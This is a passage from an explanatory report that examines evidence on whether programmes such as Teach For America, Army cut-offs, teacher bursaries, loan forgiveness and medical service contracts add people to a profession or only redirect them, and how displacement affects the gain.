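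The 65% may therefore not hold for other kinds of recruit, including those in the offer-letter experiment. A person who can't afford to move to another city may well teach in their own. Among people who hesitate over an offer letter, the share of additional teachers could be higher than 65% if their alternative is law school, or lower if it is another teaching job.

The two experiments measure the effect of adding a sentence or a few hundred dollars to TFA's offer, not how many teachers TFA adds overall. Everyone in both control groups had an offer from TFA, and the neediest people in the second experiment's control group were offered an average of almost $5,000 to help them take it up. The experiments therefore cannot show how many of the 61% who started on the usual terms would have become teachers if TFA had rejected them.

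## Comparing narrowly admitted with narrowly rejected applicants

To learn what TFA's recruits would have done if rejected, researchers can look at applicants TFA did reject. Most of these applicants differ from the recruits in whatever led TFA to reject them, but those who narrowly missed a place should closely resemble those who narrowly got in. Regression discontinuity relies on this resemblance. In *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes*, Dobbie and Fryer (2015) used the method to find out whether people who applied to TFA in 2007 were working in education a few years later.

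### How the method works

In 2007 TFA began giving each applicant it interviewed a single score, meant to predict how effectively they would teach. The score was a weighted average of marks for qualities such as perseverance, critical thinking and commitment to TFA's mission. TFA used the score as a guide and admitted people until it had filled its places.

Suppose the last place goes to someone with a score of 70. Applicants who score 90 probably differ in many ways from those who score 50, but those who score 70.1 hardly differ from those who score 69.9, and a slightly kinder interviewer could have reversed their order. If the applicants who scored 70.1 are much more likely to be working in education three years later, admission to TFA is the most likely reason.

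Usually too few people score that close to the line to compare them directly. Researchers therefore fit one curve to the outcomes of people a little below the line and another to the outcomes of people a little above it, and extend both curves to the line. The gap between the curves at the line is called the jump. People with higher scores may be more or less inclined to stay in education whether or not TFA takes them. The curves account for this as long as the inclination changes gradually with the score.

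The comparison fails if anyone can choose which side of the line an applicant falls on, for example if interviewers add a mark to get a favourite in. TFA's interviewers would have found this difficult, because they gave their marks months before TFA knew how many places it would have. Such favours would leave too many scores just above the line and too few just below, but Dobbie and Fryer found no sign of this (p = 0.551).

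TFA did not set an official cut-off, so the researchers inferred one from its decisions. They tested cut-offs at intervals of 0.0001 and kept the one that best separated the people TFA selected from the rest. Choosing the cut-off this way could exaggerate the jump in admissions. With more than 7,000 applicants, the exaggeration is probably small, and nearby cut-offs gave very similar results.

### Why researchers divide the jump

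TFA's staff reviewed borderline applications a second time, so the score did not fully determine who was selected. Crossing the cut-off raised an applicant's chance of selection by 42 percentage points, rather than the 100 points of a strict cut-off. About a fifth of the people selected turned the offer down, so the chance of completing the two years of service rose by less, 36 points.

The jump in outcomes understates the effect of serving, because many people just above the line did not serve and some just below it did. To correct for this, researchers divide:

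$$\text{effect of serving} = \frac{\text{jump in the outcome}}{\text{jump in the share who serve}}$$

In an invented example, 60 of every 100 applicants just above the line serve, compared with 24 of every 100 just below it. Later, 50 of every 100 in the higher group work in education, compared with 35 in the lower group. Being above the line makes no difference to the 24 who would serve on either side of it or the 40 who would serve on neither. The 15 extra people in education must therefore come from the other 36, who serve only if they are above the line. Serving raises their chance of working in education by 15/36, or about 42 percentage points.

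This calculation assumes that crossing the admission cutoff affects people's careers only by leading them to serve. But a rejection might put someone off teaching. The comparison would then count the loss of that teacher as a gain from TFA. Dobbie and Fryer also count people who left TFA early as not having served, although a year in a classroom may have been enough to make some of them teachers. Both problems would make the effect of serving look too large.

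### What serving did to people's careers

Dobbie and Fryer surveyed the applicants between April 2010 and May 2011, one to two years after the 2007 recruits finished their service. A K-12 school teaches any of the years from kindergarten to the end of high school. The ranges in the table come from the standard errors in Dobbie and Fryer's charts.

| Percentage points | Works in a K-12 school | Works in education of any kind |
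|---|---|---|
| Jump at the cut-off | 13.0 | 15.4 |
| Effect of serving | 36.5 | 43.3 |
| Approximate 95% range for the effect | 11 to 62 | 17 to 69 |
| Simple gap between alumni and all other applicants | 32.4 | 37.9 |

One to two years after service ended, the programme had added about 43 people to education for every 100 borderline applicants who served, or about 37 if only schools count as the profession. The ranges around both estimates are wide but exclude zero. Dividing by the jump in selection instead gives the effect of an offer, which is about 37 percentage points for education and 31 for schools. This estimate avoids the problem of people who left early.

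The last row of the table subtracts the share of other applicants in these jobs from the share of alumni. This gives slightly smaller figures than the cut-off does, even though TFA looks for people who are committed to its mission, which might inflate the gap. The difference is well within the margin of error, so it is only weak evidence that selection did not matter. The simple gap could also be smaller because it covers all alumni, and TFA's strongest recruits may have had more tempting offers outside education than borderline ones did.

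Serving changed people's views as well as their jobs. For example, it made them 35.5 percentage points more likely to believe that the achievement gap between rich and poor children can be closed. It had no clear effect on whether they wanted to work in education in the future, although the estimate was positive.

The effect on involvement in education, measured by an index that combines jobs with attitudes, was about twice as large for white and Asian applicants as for Black and Hispanic ones. Perhaps more of the Black and Hispanic applicants would have gone into education anyway. But the comparison includes only 271 Black and Hispanic applicants, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

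### Evidence on whether the effect lasts

Because a survey of one cohort cannot show whether the additional entrants stay, Dobbie and Fryer also surveyed people who applied between 2003 and 2006, before TFA used a single score. In those years TFA admitted applicants who met any of six combinations of minimum marks, such as top marks for perseverance and organisation with acceptable marks for everything else.

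Dobbie and Fryer adjusted for the effect of each mark on its own. If people with top marks in both qualities go into education more often than those separate effects would predict, Dobbie and Fryer attribute the excess to TFA, because only that combination secured a place. This assumes that the two qualities do not reinforce each other, but a person who is both persistent and well organised might do unusually well as a teacher without help from TFA.

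In all four cohorts, applicants who met the requirements were significantly more involved in education. The 2003 recruits had finished their service about five years before the survey, so this suggests that the effect lasts, but it is weaker evidence than the 2007 result. Applicants who met the requirements were about 10 percentage points more likely to answer the survey than those who did not. The chart comparing the cohorts also uses the index of jobs and attitudes, so it does not show how many of the 43 additional entrants would still be in education after five years.

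### How much the survey can support

Most people did not answer the survey. The response rate for 2007 was 39.8% among alumni and 26.6% among the other applicants, even though the researchers telephoned the second group as well as emailing them. If alumni who had left education were less willing to spend half an hour answering questions about it, the survey would exaggerate TFA's effect.

Dobbie and Fryer found that the response rate differed by only 0.3 percentage points at the cut-off. This is reassuring, but the check is not very sensitive. Passing the cut-off raised the share of people who served by only 36 points. If serving made people 13 points more likely to respond, which is the gap between the two groups, the response rate would rise by only about 5 points at the cut-off. The data just about allow for a rise of that size. Equal response rates also would not prove that the same kinds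 of people responded on each side.

The result depends heavily on the applicants who didn't respond. About 31% did, and among them the share working in schools jumped by 13 points at the cut-off. By a rough calculation, if there was no jump among the other 69%, the overall jump would be 4 points and the effect of serving about 11 points. A 6-point drop at the cut-off among non-respondents would cancel the effect. In an earlier version of the study, *The Impact of Youth Service on Future Outcomes* (2011), Dobbie and Fryer acknowledged that with so few responses, the bounds on their results included both negative and positive effects. Nothing suggests that non-respondents differed this much, and the estimates in the 2011 version were similar, at 35.5 points for working in schools and 47.5 for working in education.

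Respondents just above the cut-off also differed somewhat from those just below it. They had slightly lower college grades (by 0.06 of a grade point), higher marks for critical thinking and possibly lower marks for respect for others. Two of the 13 characteristics on the charts differ at the 5% significance level, while chance alone would produce fewer than one such difference on average. The gap in grades is too small to explain much of a 13-point jump unless grades very strongly influence who goes into education.

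Even if the estimates are right, they apply only to borderline applicants whose service in TFA depended on the cut-off. The average effect on everyone TFA admits could be larger or smaller.

### What the people who did not serve went on to do

Dobbie and Fryer say that "the vast majority" of applicants would not get involved in teaching without TFA. In their own survey, 24.3% of respondents who had not completed TFA worked in education, and 19.3% in a K-12 school. The survey took place three or four years after people applied, so these figures miss anyone who had taught for a while and left by then. They also include some people who turned down an offer or left TFA early. In the later LinkedIn follow-up, about a third of the neediest admitted applicants who did not start with TFA taught elsewhere that year.

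Most applicants seem unlikely to have taught without the programme, but "vast majority" is probably too strong. The estimates in the table do not depend on the remark, because narrowly rejected applicants who entered education anyway raise the outcomes below the admission cutoff and so reduce the jump at it.

### Comparing alumni with people who turned TFA down

An older study, *Assessing the Effects of Voluntary Youth Service* (McAdam and Brandt, 2009), used a different comparison group to examine whether service makes people better citizens. It surveyed everyone TFA had accepted between 1993 and 1998, and compared those who completed the two years with those who dropped out and those who declined the offer. According to The Hechinger Report, completers believed more strongly in civic participation than those who declined, but took part less. Education Week reported that completers also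 voted and gave to charity less than both other groups, although they still did better than people their age in general.

TFA's alumni therefore look less public-spirited than people who declined a place and more so than their age group as a whole, but neither comparison shows what effect TFA had on them. Most people their age never wanted to join TFA, so they were probably less civic-minded from the start. Those who declined seem a better match because they had wanted to join and had impressed the selectors, but they also had a reason to say no. Alumni will look less engaged when compared with someone who turned TFA down for the Peace Corps, and more engaged when compared with someone who turned it down for a job at a bank.

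The same problem would affect a study of careers. A comparison with people who declined a place will make TFA appear to add few teachers if many of them declined because a school near home had already hired them, but many teachers if most declined for better-paid work. People who drop out are also a poor comparison group, since they may have left because they disliked teaching, and they have already experienced part of the programme. Narrowly rejected applicants have the advantage that TFA, rather than the applicants themselves, decided that they would not join.

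*Civilian national service programs can powerfully increase youth voter turnout* (Mo, Holbein and Elder, 2022) used the cut-off method and found that scoring just above the cut-off made applicants more likely to vote. McAdam and Brandt's results would suggest the opposite. The choice of comparison group may explain the difference, but the two studies also cover different cohorts.

Mo and colleagues had better data than either earlier study. They matched TFA's records for 2007 to 2015 with a national file of about 200 million registered voters, so they did not have to rely on people to report whether they had voted. The file also let them check that applicants on either side of the admission cutoff had voted at almost the same rate before they applied. Mo and Conn (2017), in *When Do the Advantaged See the Disadvantages of Others?*, used more than 32,000 survey responses and 120,000 application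 files to study applicants' beliefs over the same years. The large sample greatly reduces the effect of chance, but only about a quarter of applicants answered, so non-response remains a problem. Neither study measured careers. Linking the same application records to school payrolls would be a good way to check Dobbie and Fryer's result.

### The Army's test-score cut-offs

The Army has cut-offs too: it rarely accepts anyone who scores below 31 on its aptitude test, and it often reserves bonuses for people who score at least 50. *Army Service in the All-Volunteer Era* (Greenberg, Gudgeon and colleagues, 2022) used tax and service records, rather than a survey, to follow about 2.6 million people who applied for active duty between 1990 and 2011. Of 28 comparisons of applicants' characteristics on either side of the two cut-offs, only one showed a difference at the 5% level.

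Scoring 31 or more at the first attempt raised the chance of ever serving in the military by only 10 percentage points, partly because many people who passed never joined. Another reason is that applicants who fail can try again after a month, and 38% of those who scored between 26 and 30 did so. Since the Army makes few exceptions to the cut-off, this suggests that at most about 38% of the people just below it went on to enlist, and fewer if some failed again. For those who did enlist, missing the cut-off only delayed their entry. An evaluator who checked on rejected applicants after a week would have missed these later enlistments.

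Retakes also affect which score researchers should use. When Greenberg and colleagues plotted each person's most recent score, they found far too many scores just above both lines, because people had retaken the test until they passed. Those just above the lines therefore included the most determined applicants, who might well have done better in any career. The researchers avoided this problem by using each person's first score.

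Most people kept out by the lower cut-off seem to have found civilian work. Serving raised the chance of having any paid job in a given year by about 7 percentage points in the first three years, and had no clear effect in the long run. Those who stayed out earned roughly $11,000 a year less at first, but were 8 percentage points more likely to be in college during the early years. Few of them can have joined another service instead, because passing the cut-off had only a modest effect on enlistment outside the active-duty Army, and the other services generally required higher scores. Most of the people who served because they passed therefore added to the military as a whole, not just to the Army.

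At the upper cut-off, 16% of those who scored between 45 and 49 took the test again. Reaching 50 raised the chance of serving by 6 percentage points, mostly by making people eligible for a bonus. The average bonus was $3,780 for recruits whose final score was 50 and $1,620 for those whose final score was 49. But the Army sometimes also required a score of 50 from applicants with an equivalency certificate instead of a high-school diploma, so the increase was not due only to money.

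Greenberg and colleagues also compared all applicants who enlisted with all who did not, and estimated a larger effect on earnings than they had at the cut-offs. They offer two explanations. The people who enlisted may have been likely to earn more anyway, in which case the simple comparison is wrong. Or service may raise earnings more for the average recruit than for one near a cut-off, in which case both estimates could be right for the people they describe.

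## Scholarships and bonuses tied to service in teaching, medicine and law

Governments and universities also pay people to enter civilian professions, usually on condition that they work for some years where they are needed. The payment may be a scholarship for a student, a bonus for a new teacher or the cancellation of a loan after several years in the job. *Do Financial Incentives Help Low-Performing Schools Attract and Keep Academically Talented Teachers?* (Steele, Murnane and Willett, 2009) reports that at least 44 US states offered such incentives to doctors and 25 used them in 2004 to recruit teachers for shortage subjects.

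Like enlistment bonuses, this money may add people to a profession, redirect them within it or go to people already committed to it. The balance depends partly on when people receive the offer. A 16-year-old can still choose almost any career, but someone halfway through teacher training has mostly chosen already. Loan relief after five years of working in a school can influence only those who knew about it when they took the job or decided to stay.

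### Loan relief for working teachers

The US government's Teacher Loan Forgiveness programme cancels between $5,000 and $17,500 of student debt for teachers who spend five consecutive years in high-need schools. In *The Value of Student Debt Relief and the Role of Administrative Barriers*, Jacob, Jones and Keys (2024) used the programme's eligibility cut-offs to compare teachers and ran a randomised trial that gave some teachers information about the programme. Neither being eligible nor receiving the information changed teachers' employment decisions.

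The information did increase applications from teachers who had already completed their five years. These teachers had done the work before they received the information, so the extra payments added no teachers, even though an administrator might count the applications as a success. The payments may still have been fair to people who had earned the money.

Teachers said in surveys that they valued debt relief, so the result doesn't show that they are indifferent to it. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, only two-thirds of teachers who had graduated in 2008 knew about the programme by 2018, and fewer than a fifth had taken part. Jacob and colleagues think many teachers are also put off by having to find out which schools qualify, keep employment records, get their employers to sign forms and deal with loan companies. A simpler scheme that students heard about before choosing a career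 might work better.

Florida's loan forgiveness and bonuses seem to have done more, judging by Chalkbeat's *A simple solution for solving teacher shortages* (2017), which describes a study by Li Feng and Tim Sass. But Florida was trying to keep teachers in hard-to-fill posts, which gives schools more years of teaching without bringing new people into the profession.

### California's fellowship for trainees

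California's Governor's Teaching Fellowship offered $20,000 to academically strong trainees who agreed to teach for four years in schools in the bottom half of the state's rankings. Those who left early had to repay $5,000 for each year they didn't complete. The state awarded about 1,200 fellowships in 2000–01 and 2001–02, then ended the scheme because of its overheads and a budget shortage.

Steele and colleagues compared people who trained while the short-lived fellowship existed with those who trained just before or after. Their sample was 27,106 trainees with loan-forgiveness contracts from the state, including 718 fellows. They estimate that a fellowship raised the chance of starting work in a low-performing school within two years by 28 percentage points, with a 95% range of 14.5 to 41.6.

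Only about 5% of the trainees in the fellowship years became fellows, so a 28-point effect on them would raise the rate for all trainees in those years by 1.4 points. A small change in the job market could easily do the same. The researchers therefore also used the selectors' preference for some kinds of trainee. Candidates at the University of California were over 20 points more likely to receive a fellowship than similar candidates elsewhere, so an effect of the fellowship should show up mostly among them. This still assumes that the end of the dot-com boom did not change the plans of University of California trainees more than those of others. Estimates were similar without the earliest cohorts (32 points) or without the latest (28 points).

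A simple comparison between fellows and similar trainees gives only 13.6 points, because the selectors chose people with strong academic records. These people probably had better offers elsewhere, so without the fellowship they would have been less likely than other trainees to take jobs in poor schools. Applicants were presumably keen to work in such schools, which on its own would have raised the figure.

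About two in every seven fellows therefore worked in a low-performing school because of the money. Steele and colleagues also mistakenly apply this fraction to just the fellows who took such jobs, among whom the share must be higher. If about half of all fellows took these jobs, which fits the study's other figures, then 28 of every 50 who took them would not have done so without the money.

California paid each fellow $20,000, which changed the choice of about two in seven. After repayments, the programme cost roughly $69,100 for each person it influenced, or $19,600 for each additional year of teaching in these schools.

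These are the costs of changing where people teach. A fellow who would otherwise have taught in a wealthy suburb counts fully towards the 28 points but adds nobody to the profession. Some fellows might not have taught at all without the money, since between 29% and 43% of trainees in the data reported no teaching job within two years (the paper gives two different figures), but the study did not estimate how many. Its method also assumes that the fellowship did not lead anyone to start training. That seems reasonable for a little-publicised scheme that the state announced in mid-November, but it means the study could not have detected people who trained because of the fellowship.

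California's loan-forgiveness contracts would have been an even worse measure of recruitment, because between 1999 and 2003 the state issued, on average, 86% more of these contracts each year than first-time teaching licences.

### A bonus and a short course in Massachusetts

Massachusetts tried to reach people before they had begun to train. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 19B*, the law behind the state's $20,000 signing bonus, aims to attract high achievers "who would otherwise not consider a career in teaching". The state paid recipients $8,000 in their first year and $4,000 in each of the next three. It also trained them in a seven-week summer course, so they could skip the much longer programmes at education schools.

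In *New Teachers and the Massachusetts Signing Bonus*, Liu, Johnson and Peske (2004) interviewed 13 of the first 59 recipients over time. The money had very little influence on their decision to teach, and the quick route into the job mattered far more. This is plausible for people changing careers, because two years without a salary could easily cost them more than $20,000. Cathie Clement, a lawyer who became a mathematics teacher through the scheme, told CommonWealth Beacon that she would have become a teacher anyway.

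*The Massachusetts Signing Bonus Program for New Teachers* (Fowler, 2003) describes a larger survey with similar results. Of those who completed the summer course, 76% said they would have taken it without a bonus, while 61% said they would not have entered a classroom without the fast route.

The 76% figure may understate how useful the bonus was. Only 62% of the people who completed the course had received one, so the other 38% had evidently taken it without a bonus. If the survey included them and they all answered accordingly, then about 39% of recipients needed the bonus. The figure also relies on people's own accounts of what they would have done otherwise, and they may not like to say that they became teachers for the money.

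Fowler uses the survey to estimate how many teachers the course and the bonus together added. Of 444 people who completed the course between 1999 and 2001, the state could confirm that 321 were teaching in its public schools in 2001–02. Applying the survey's 61% to those 321 gives 196 additional teachers, of whom about 67 worked in high-need districts.

The true number could be higher, because the state could not trace another 79 people. If they were all teaching, the same calculation would give 244. It could also be lower, because people who had always wanted to teach may have been more likely to stay, in which case fewer than 61% of those still teaching were additional. More than a quarter of the people who took the course in 2000 had already trained as teachers or had substantial teaching experience.

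By Fowler's count, 46% of the first group of recipients had stopped teaching after three years, compared with 20% of new teachers nationally. The state's education commissioner replied that only 10% of everyone who took the course had left over three years. That figure matches the 44 out of 444 people known to have stopped by autumn 2001, but it includes people who had only just started work and counts those the state could not trace as having stayed.

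In 2002 Massachusetts stopped giving bonuses to people on the summer course and offered them to students at education schools and other year-long programmes. *Mass. Bonus Program To Favor Ed. Schools* (Archer, 2002) reports that officials made the change because most people on the course would have applied without the money. But each programme was to nominate recipients from its incoming class, and people who have enrolled in a year of teacher training are probably at least as committed to teaching as those on the summer course. The change may have produced better-prepared teachers, but it seems unlikely to have drawn in more people who would not otherwise have taught.

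### Bursaries in England

England uses bursaries to attract graduates into teacher training and pays more in subjects that are short of teachers. For 2024–25 it offered £28,000 in mathematics, physics, chemistry and computing, and £10,000 in English, music and art, according to *Teacher training bursaries boost teacher retention* (Tes). In October 2025 the government announced bursaries and scholarships of up to £31,000 (National Foundation for Educational Research, 2025).

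*The impact of training bursaries on teacher recruitment and retention* (McLean, Tang and Worth, 2023) combined trainee records with a census of school staff to see how many people trained, qualified and then worked in state schools. A £10,000 larger bursary was associated with 18% more trainees in the subject and raised the share of trainees entering teaching by 1.6 percentage points. *Boosting teacher bursaries would have greater impact than raising pay* (Schools Week) reports that people who trained because of a bursary were as likely as other trainees to enter teaching and stay.

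Suppose a subject has 1,000 trainees, 75% of whom go on to teach, and its bursary rises by £10,000, from £15,000 to £25,000. It would then have 1,180 trainees, of whom 76.6% would teach, so the number of new teachers would rise from 750 to about 904. The total cost would rise from £15 million to £29.5 million, an increase of about £94,000 for each extra teacher. Most of the extra money would go to the 1,000 people who would have trained anyway. They would make up 85% of those paid, about the same share as for the Army's larger enlistment bonus.

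The 18% is an association, and it may understate the effect of bursaries. The government has reason to raise bursaries in subjects that are short of recruits and to cut them when recruitment is easy, as it did during the pandemic. Large bursaries would then tend to coincide with poor recruitment, even if they helped.

The figure could also overstate the gain to teaching as a whole. An engineering graduate might train to teach physics instead of design and technology because the bursary is larger, and someone who expects a larger bursary next year might delay training. In both cases, the physics department gains a teacher but the profession does not gain one in the long run.

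The government also tested paying teachers later. In a pilot, it cut the mathematics bursary from £25,000 to £20,000 and added two payments, worth at least £5,000, in the third and fifth years of teaching. The *Evaluation of the phased maths bursaries pilot* (CFE Research and FFT Education Datalab, 2023) found that prospective trainees knew more about bursaries than about the later payments. The later payments can't attract people who haven't heard of them, though they may help to keep those people in teaching.

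The 2023 NFER study found that bursaries and later payments added similar numbers of teachers. A simulation in a later NFER report, *Do retention payments for early career teachers work?*, found bursaries considerably more cost-effective, and NFER thinks the official evaluation supports this. But NFER also says it has only weak evidence that the later payments improve retention, so the comparison could change.

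### Recruiting teachers at school

The Teacher Academy of Maryland offers career courses to high school students who might want to teach. The state's public high schools adopted the programme at different times, and Blazar, Gao and colleagues (2024) used these differences to estimate its effect in *Do Grow-Your-Own Programs Work?*. Students exposed to the programme were 0.6 percentage points more likely to become teachers, a relative increase of 47%.

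These two figures imply that about 1.3% would have become teachers without the programme. That rate is so low that "exposed" students probably means everyone at a school that offered the programme, including the many who never took it. Of 1,000 such students, 19 would become teachers instead of 13, so about a third of the teachers from these schools would be additional entrants. Only some of the 1,000 take the courses, so the effect on those who do must be much larger than 0.6 percentage points, unless the programme also influences their classmates.

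Teenagers who sign up for teaching courses are already more interested in teaching than their classmates, but that does not bias a comparison of whole schools. The comparison would still be biased if schools adopted the programme just as more of their students were becoming interested in teaching for other reasons.

The effect was concentrated among girls, at 1.4 percentage points for white girls (a 39% increase) and 0.7 percentage points for Black girls (an 80% increase). The programme also raised wages by 5% on average and by 18% for Black girls, so it doesn't seem to have drawn students away from better-paid work.

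The University of Maryland's *Maryland Sees Return on Investment in Grow-Your-Own Programs* puts the increase at 45% within ten years. Over a period that long, probably little of the increase comes from people entering teaching sooner than they would have anyway. Some of it may still be redirection, since a programme meant to produce local teachers could keep people in Maryland who would otherwise have taught in another state.

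Education Week (2026) reports that many participants never reach the last part of the programme, in which they practise teaching. Enrolment is therefore a poor guide to how many will teach.

North Carolina also recruited at high schools, but the available figures give much less evidence of how many additional people became teachers. The state's Teaching Fellows programme recruited nearly 11,000 students between 1986 and 2011, giving them competitive four-year scholarships in return for agreeing to teach (Public School Forum of North Carolina, 2016). In 2013–14, more than 5,000 of them were teaching or had administrative jobs in the state's schools, according to Public Ed Works.

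That is nearly half, and it understates how many went on to teach, because some of the last recruits were still at university and others had taught for years and left. But a count of placements doesn't measure how many teachers the scholarship added, since a student who applies for one at 17 may well have already decided to teach.

### Doctors who agree to serve

Medical schemes mostly try to change where people work. Bärnighausen and Bloom (2009), in *Financial incentives for return of service in underserved areas*, reviewed contracts that pay health workers or students for agreeing to work several years in areas short of staff. Their search found 10,495 articles, of which they kept 43 studies, 34 of them on American schemes.

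*Interventions for supporting nurse retention in rural and remote areas*, a later review, groups the results of these studies by what they measure. Of 68 results, 41 describe only the participants, such as how many took up posts, stayed or were satisfied. Another 20 concern the effect on individuals, and seven the effect on the population or the health system. Most of the results therefore cannot show whether an area ended up with more doctors than it would have had otherwise.

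In *Designing financial-incentive programmes for return of medical service in underserved areas*, also from 2009, Bärnighausen and Bloom separate several ways a scheme might help. It can draw people who would have trained anyway into underserved areas, pay to train people who otherwise would not have become health workers, or persuade people who would have worked in an underserved area anyway to stay longer. Only the second adds entrants to the profession, and even then it may not raise the total if medical schools have a fixed number of places.

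Comparing volunteers with other doctors cannot easily separate these effects. Suppose a medical student grew up in a remote village and plans to return. A contract to work there for five years pays her tuition and requires little change to her plans. A classmate who wants to be a heart surgeon in a large city would have to give up a lot, so he is much less likely to sign. Twenty years later, a larger share of the students who signed than of those who didn't will be working in villages, even if the contract did not change anybody's plans.

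*A systematic review of strategies to recruit and retain primary care doctors* describes two Japanese studies of students who received free medical training in return for nine years' service in their home region. After the nine years, they were 4.2 times as likely as other students to work in rural areas. The contract may have caused much of this difference, because after nine years a doctor may have a house, a family and loyal patients in the region. But the students who accepted the contract may also have already been much more willing than others to live there.

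The bias can also go the other way. The US National Health Service Corps pays medical students' tuition and living costs in return for two years in an underserved community. Only 14% of its doctors expected, when they began work, to stay in the same place for more than five years, while 70% of other doctors intended to practise in underserved areas for that long (*Medical education interventions influencing physician distribution into underserved communities*). These figures are not fully comparable, because a doctor can move from one underserved area to another.

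More importantly, the doctors outside the Corps had chosen such places without its money, so they were probably unusually committed. If the Corps' doctors would otherwise have worked in wealthy suburbs, the Corps gave poor areas two years of care from each of them, even if they all left afterwards. Their low retention does not show that the Corps only paid people who would have come anyway.

A West Virginia study found a smaller gap. Of the 44 doctors who had received incentives, 14 (32%) stayed after their obligations ended, compared with 41 of the 108 (38%) who had received none. With so few doctors, the true rate for those who received incentives could be anywhere from about 23 points lower to 10 points higher than for those who didn't.

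### Two forms of aid at a law school

New York University's law school assigned financial aid by lottery to students admitted between 1998 and 2001, so students did not choose their own package. *Educational Debt Burden and Career Choice* (Field, 2009) compares the two packages, which had equal monetary value. One gave students a loan, which the school would repay if they worked in public-interest law, for example as legal-aid lawyers. The other paid their tuition, but they had to reimburse the school if they did other work. Under both packages, students who took public-interest jobs ended up with free tuition and those who joined commercial firms had to pay.

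Even so, students with the tuition package were 36% to 45% more likely than those with loans to take a first job in public-interest law. If 30 of every 100 students with loans took such jobs, for example, about 41 to 44 of every 100 with the tuition package would. Field attributes this to people's dislike of being in debt, even when they can expect someone else to repay it.

This explanation is compatible with the finding that loans worked about as well as grants for TFA's neediest recruits, who were short of cash. Both groups of law students had their tuition covered, so they differed mainly in whether they felt they were in debt.

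When the school announced the lottery results before students enrolled, those offered the tuition package were twice as likely to enrol. The package may have attracted students who already wanted public-interest work, which complicates the comparison of careers. Field therefore takes the 36% to 45% figure from classes in which the offer had not affected who enrolled.

The experiment shows that the form of aid changed which kind of law people practised. It does not show that either package added lawyers, because the students had already been admitted to law school, and those who turned down New York University may have gone to another one. Steele and colleagues also point out that the experiment did not compare either package with no aid.

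*Constrained After College* comes closer to such a test. In the early 2000s, a highly selective university replaced the loans in its financial aid with grants. The study finds that debt led graduates to choose jobs with substantially higher salaries and made them less likely to take low-paid public-interest jobs. Reducing students' debt may therefore bring more people into such jobs, but the result covers public-interest jobs in general and doesn't show how many people entered any one profession.

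### Which schemes added people

Maryland's programme has the best evidence that it brought additional people into the profession, followed by England's bursaries. For most of the others, the evidence either covers only where people worked or lacks a suitable comparison.

| Scheme | Comparison | Main result | Outcome counted | Evidence of additional entrants to the profession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
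| Teacher Academy of Maryland | Schools that adopted it at different times | 0.6 points, or 47%, more likely to teach | Becoming a teacher | Yes |
| England's training bursaries | Trainee numbers at different bursary levels | 18% more trainees for each £10,000 | Training in a subject, then state-school teaching | Probably, though some trainees may have switched subject or waited |
| Massachusetts summer course | None; participants' own answers | 61% would not have taught without the fast route | Entering a classroom | Weak |
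| Massachusetts signing bonus | None; participants' own answers | 76% would have taken the course without it | Taking the summer course | Very weak |
| North Carolina Teaching Fellows | None | Over 5,000 of nearly 11,000 in the state's schools | Working in the state's schools | None; a placement count |
| California teaching fellowship | Trainees from earlier and later years | 28 points more likely to take such a job | Starting work in a low-performing school | None; changed placement |
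| Federal Teacher Loan Forgiveness | Eligibility cut-offs and a randomised trial | No change | Teachers' employment decisions | None; no change in placement either |
| Medical return-of-service schemes | Mostly none, or doctors without a contract | Varies by scheme | Working or staying in an underserved area | None; possibly changed placement |
| New York University law aid | Lottery between two aid packages | 36–45% higher rate with tuition aid | First job in public-interest law | None; changed placement |

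## When the post would have been filled anyway

The Teacher Academy of Maryland seems to have added about six teachers for every 1,000 students at the schools that offered it. But if Maryland's schools would have filled all their posts anyway, those six people took jobs that six others would have had, and the state has no more teachers than before. The studies of TFA applicants have the same limitation. Dobbie and Fryer found that serving in TFA changed applicants' careers, but they did not study the people who would otherwise have had the applicants' jobs.

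Judging a recruitment programme requires considering displacement as well as additional entrants. A recruit who fills a post that would have stayed empty adds all of their work to the profession. If someone else would have filled the post, the profession gains only the difference between the two people's work, plus any work the displaced person does elsewhere in the profession. A school with five good applicants for each job gains only the difference, as does an army that would have met its target without the recruit.

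### Ten posts

Suppose a programme brings ten additional entrants into teaching, and they take ten posts for a year. An ordinary new teacher does one unit of work in that time, and each recruit does 1.1 because the programme selects well. If v of the ten posts would have stayed vacant all year, the profession gains

$$\text{gain} = v \times r + (10 - v) \times (r - d + a)$$

Here r is a recruit's work (1.1), d is the work the displaced person would have done in the same post (1.0), and a is the work the average displaced person adds elsewhere in the profession. In the table, either all the displaced people leave teaching (a = 0) or half of them take posts that would otherwise have stayed empty (a = 0.5).

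| Posts that would have stayed vacant | Extra teachers if all the displaced leave | Gain in units of work | Extra teachers if half find empty posts | Gain in units of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 11 |

A study that followed only the recruits would report ten additional entrants in every row, but the gain ranges from one unit of work to eleven. Vacancies matter much more here than the quality of the recruits. If each recruit did only 0.9 units of work and all the displaced people left teaching, the profession would lose one unit if there were no vacancies, but gain one if two of the posts would otherwise have been empty.

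Vacancies are usually partial. A post that would have stood empty for three months of a ten-month school year counts as 0.3 of a vacancy. While a post is empty, the school hires a substitute or combines two classes, so assuming that none of the work gets done overstates what the recruit adds.

The displaced person may also displace somebody else. A teacher who loses a job to a recruit may take one in the next town that another applicant would have got. The chain ends when someone leaves the profession or takes a post that would otherwise have stayed empty. The formula also ignores the work people do after they leave. Someone who becomes a nurse instead of a teacher is a loss to teaching but not necessarily to the public.

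### TFA teachers and their colleagues

The research firm Mathematica ran three experiments to estimate the difference between TFA teachers and others (r − d in the formula), using students' test scores. The researchers randomly assigned students to a TFA teacher or another teacher in the same school and grade, because head teachers might otherwise give new teachers easier or harder classes.

*The Effects of Teach For America on Students* (Decker, Mayer and Glazerman, 2004) covered primary schools in six of the 15 regions where TFA then worked. Students with TFA teachers scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in mathematics, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th, or roughly one extra month of learning. Reading scores did not differ significantly.

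*The Effectiveness of Secondary Math Teachers from Teach For America* (Clark, Chiang and colleagues, 2013) found a gain of 0.07 standard deviations among older students, equivalent to an estimated 2.6 months of extra learning. The effect in the primary schools was larger in standard deviations but equivalent to fewer months, presumably because older students' scores rise much less in a year.

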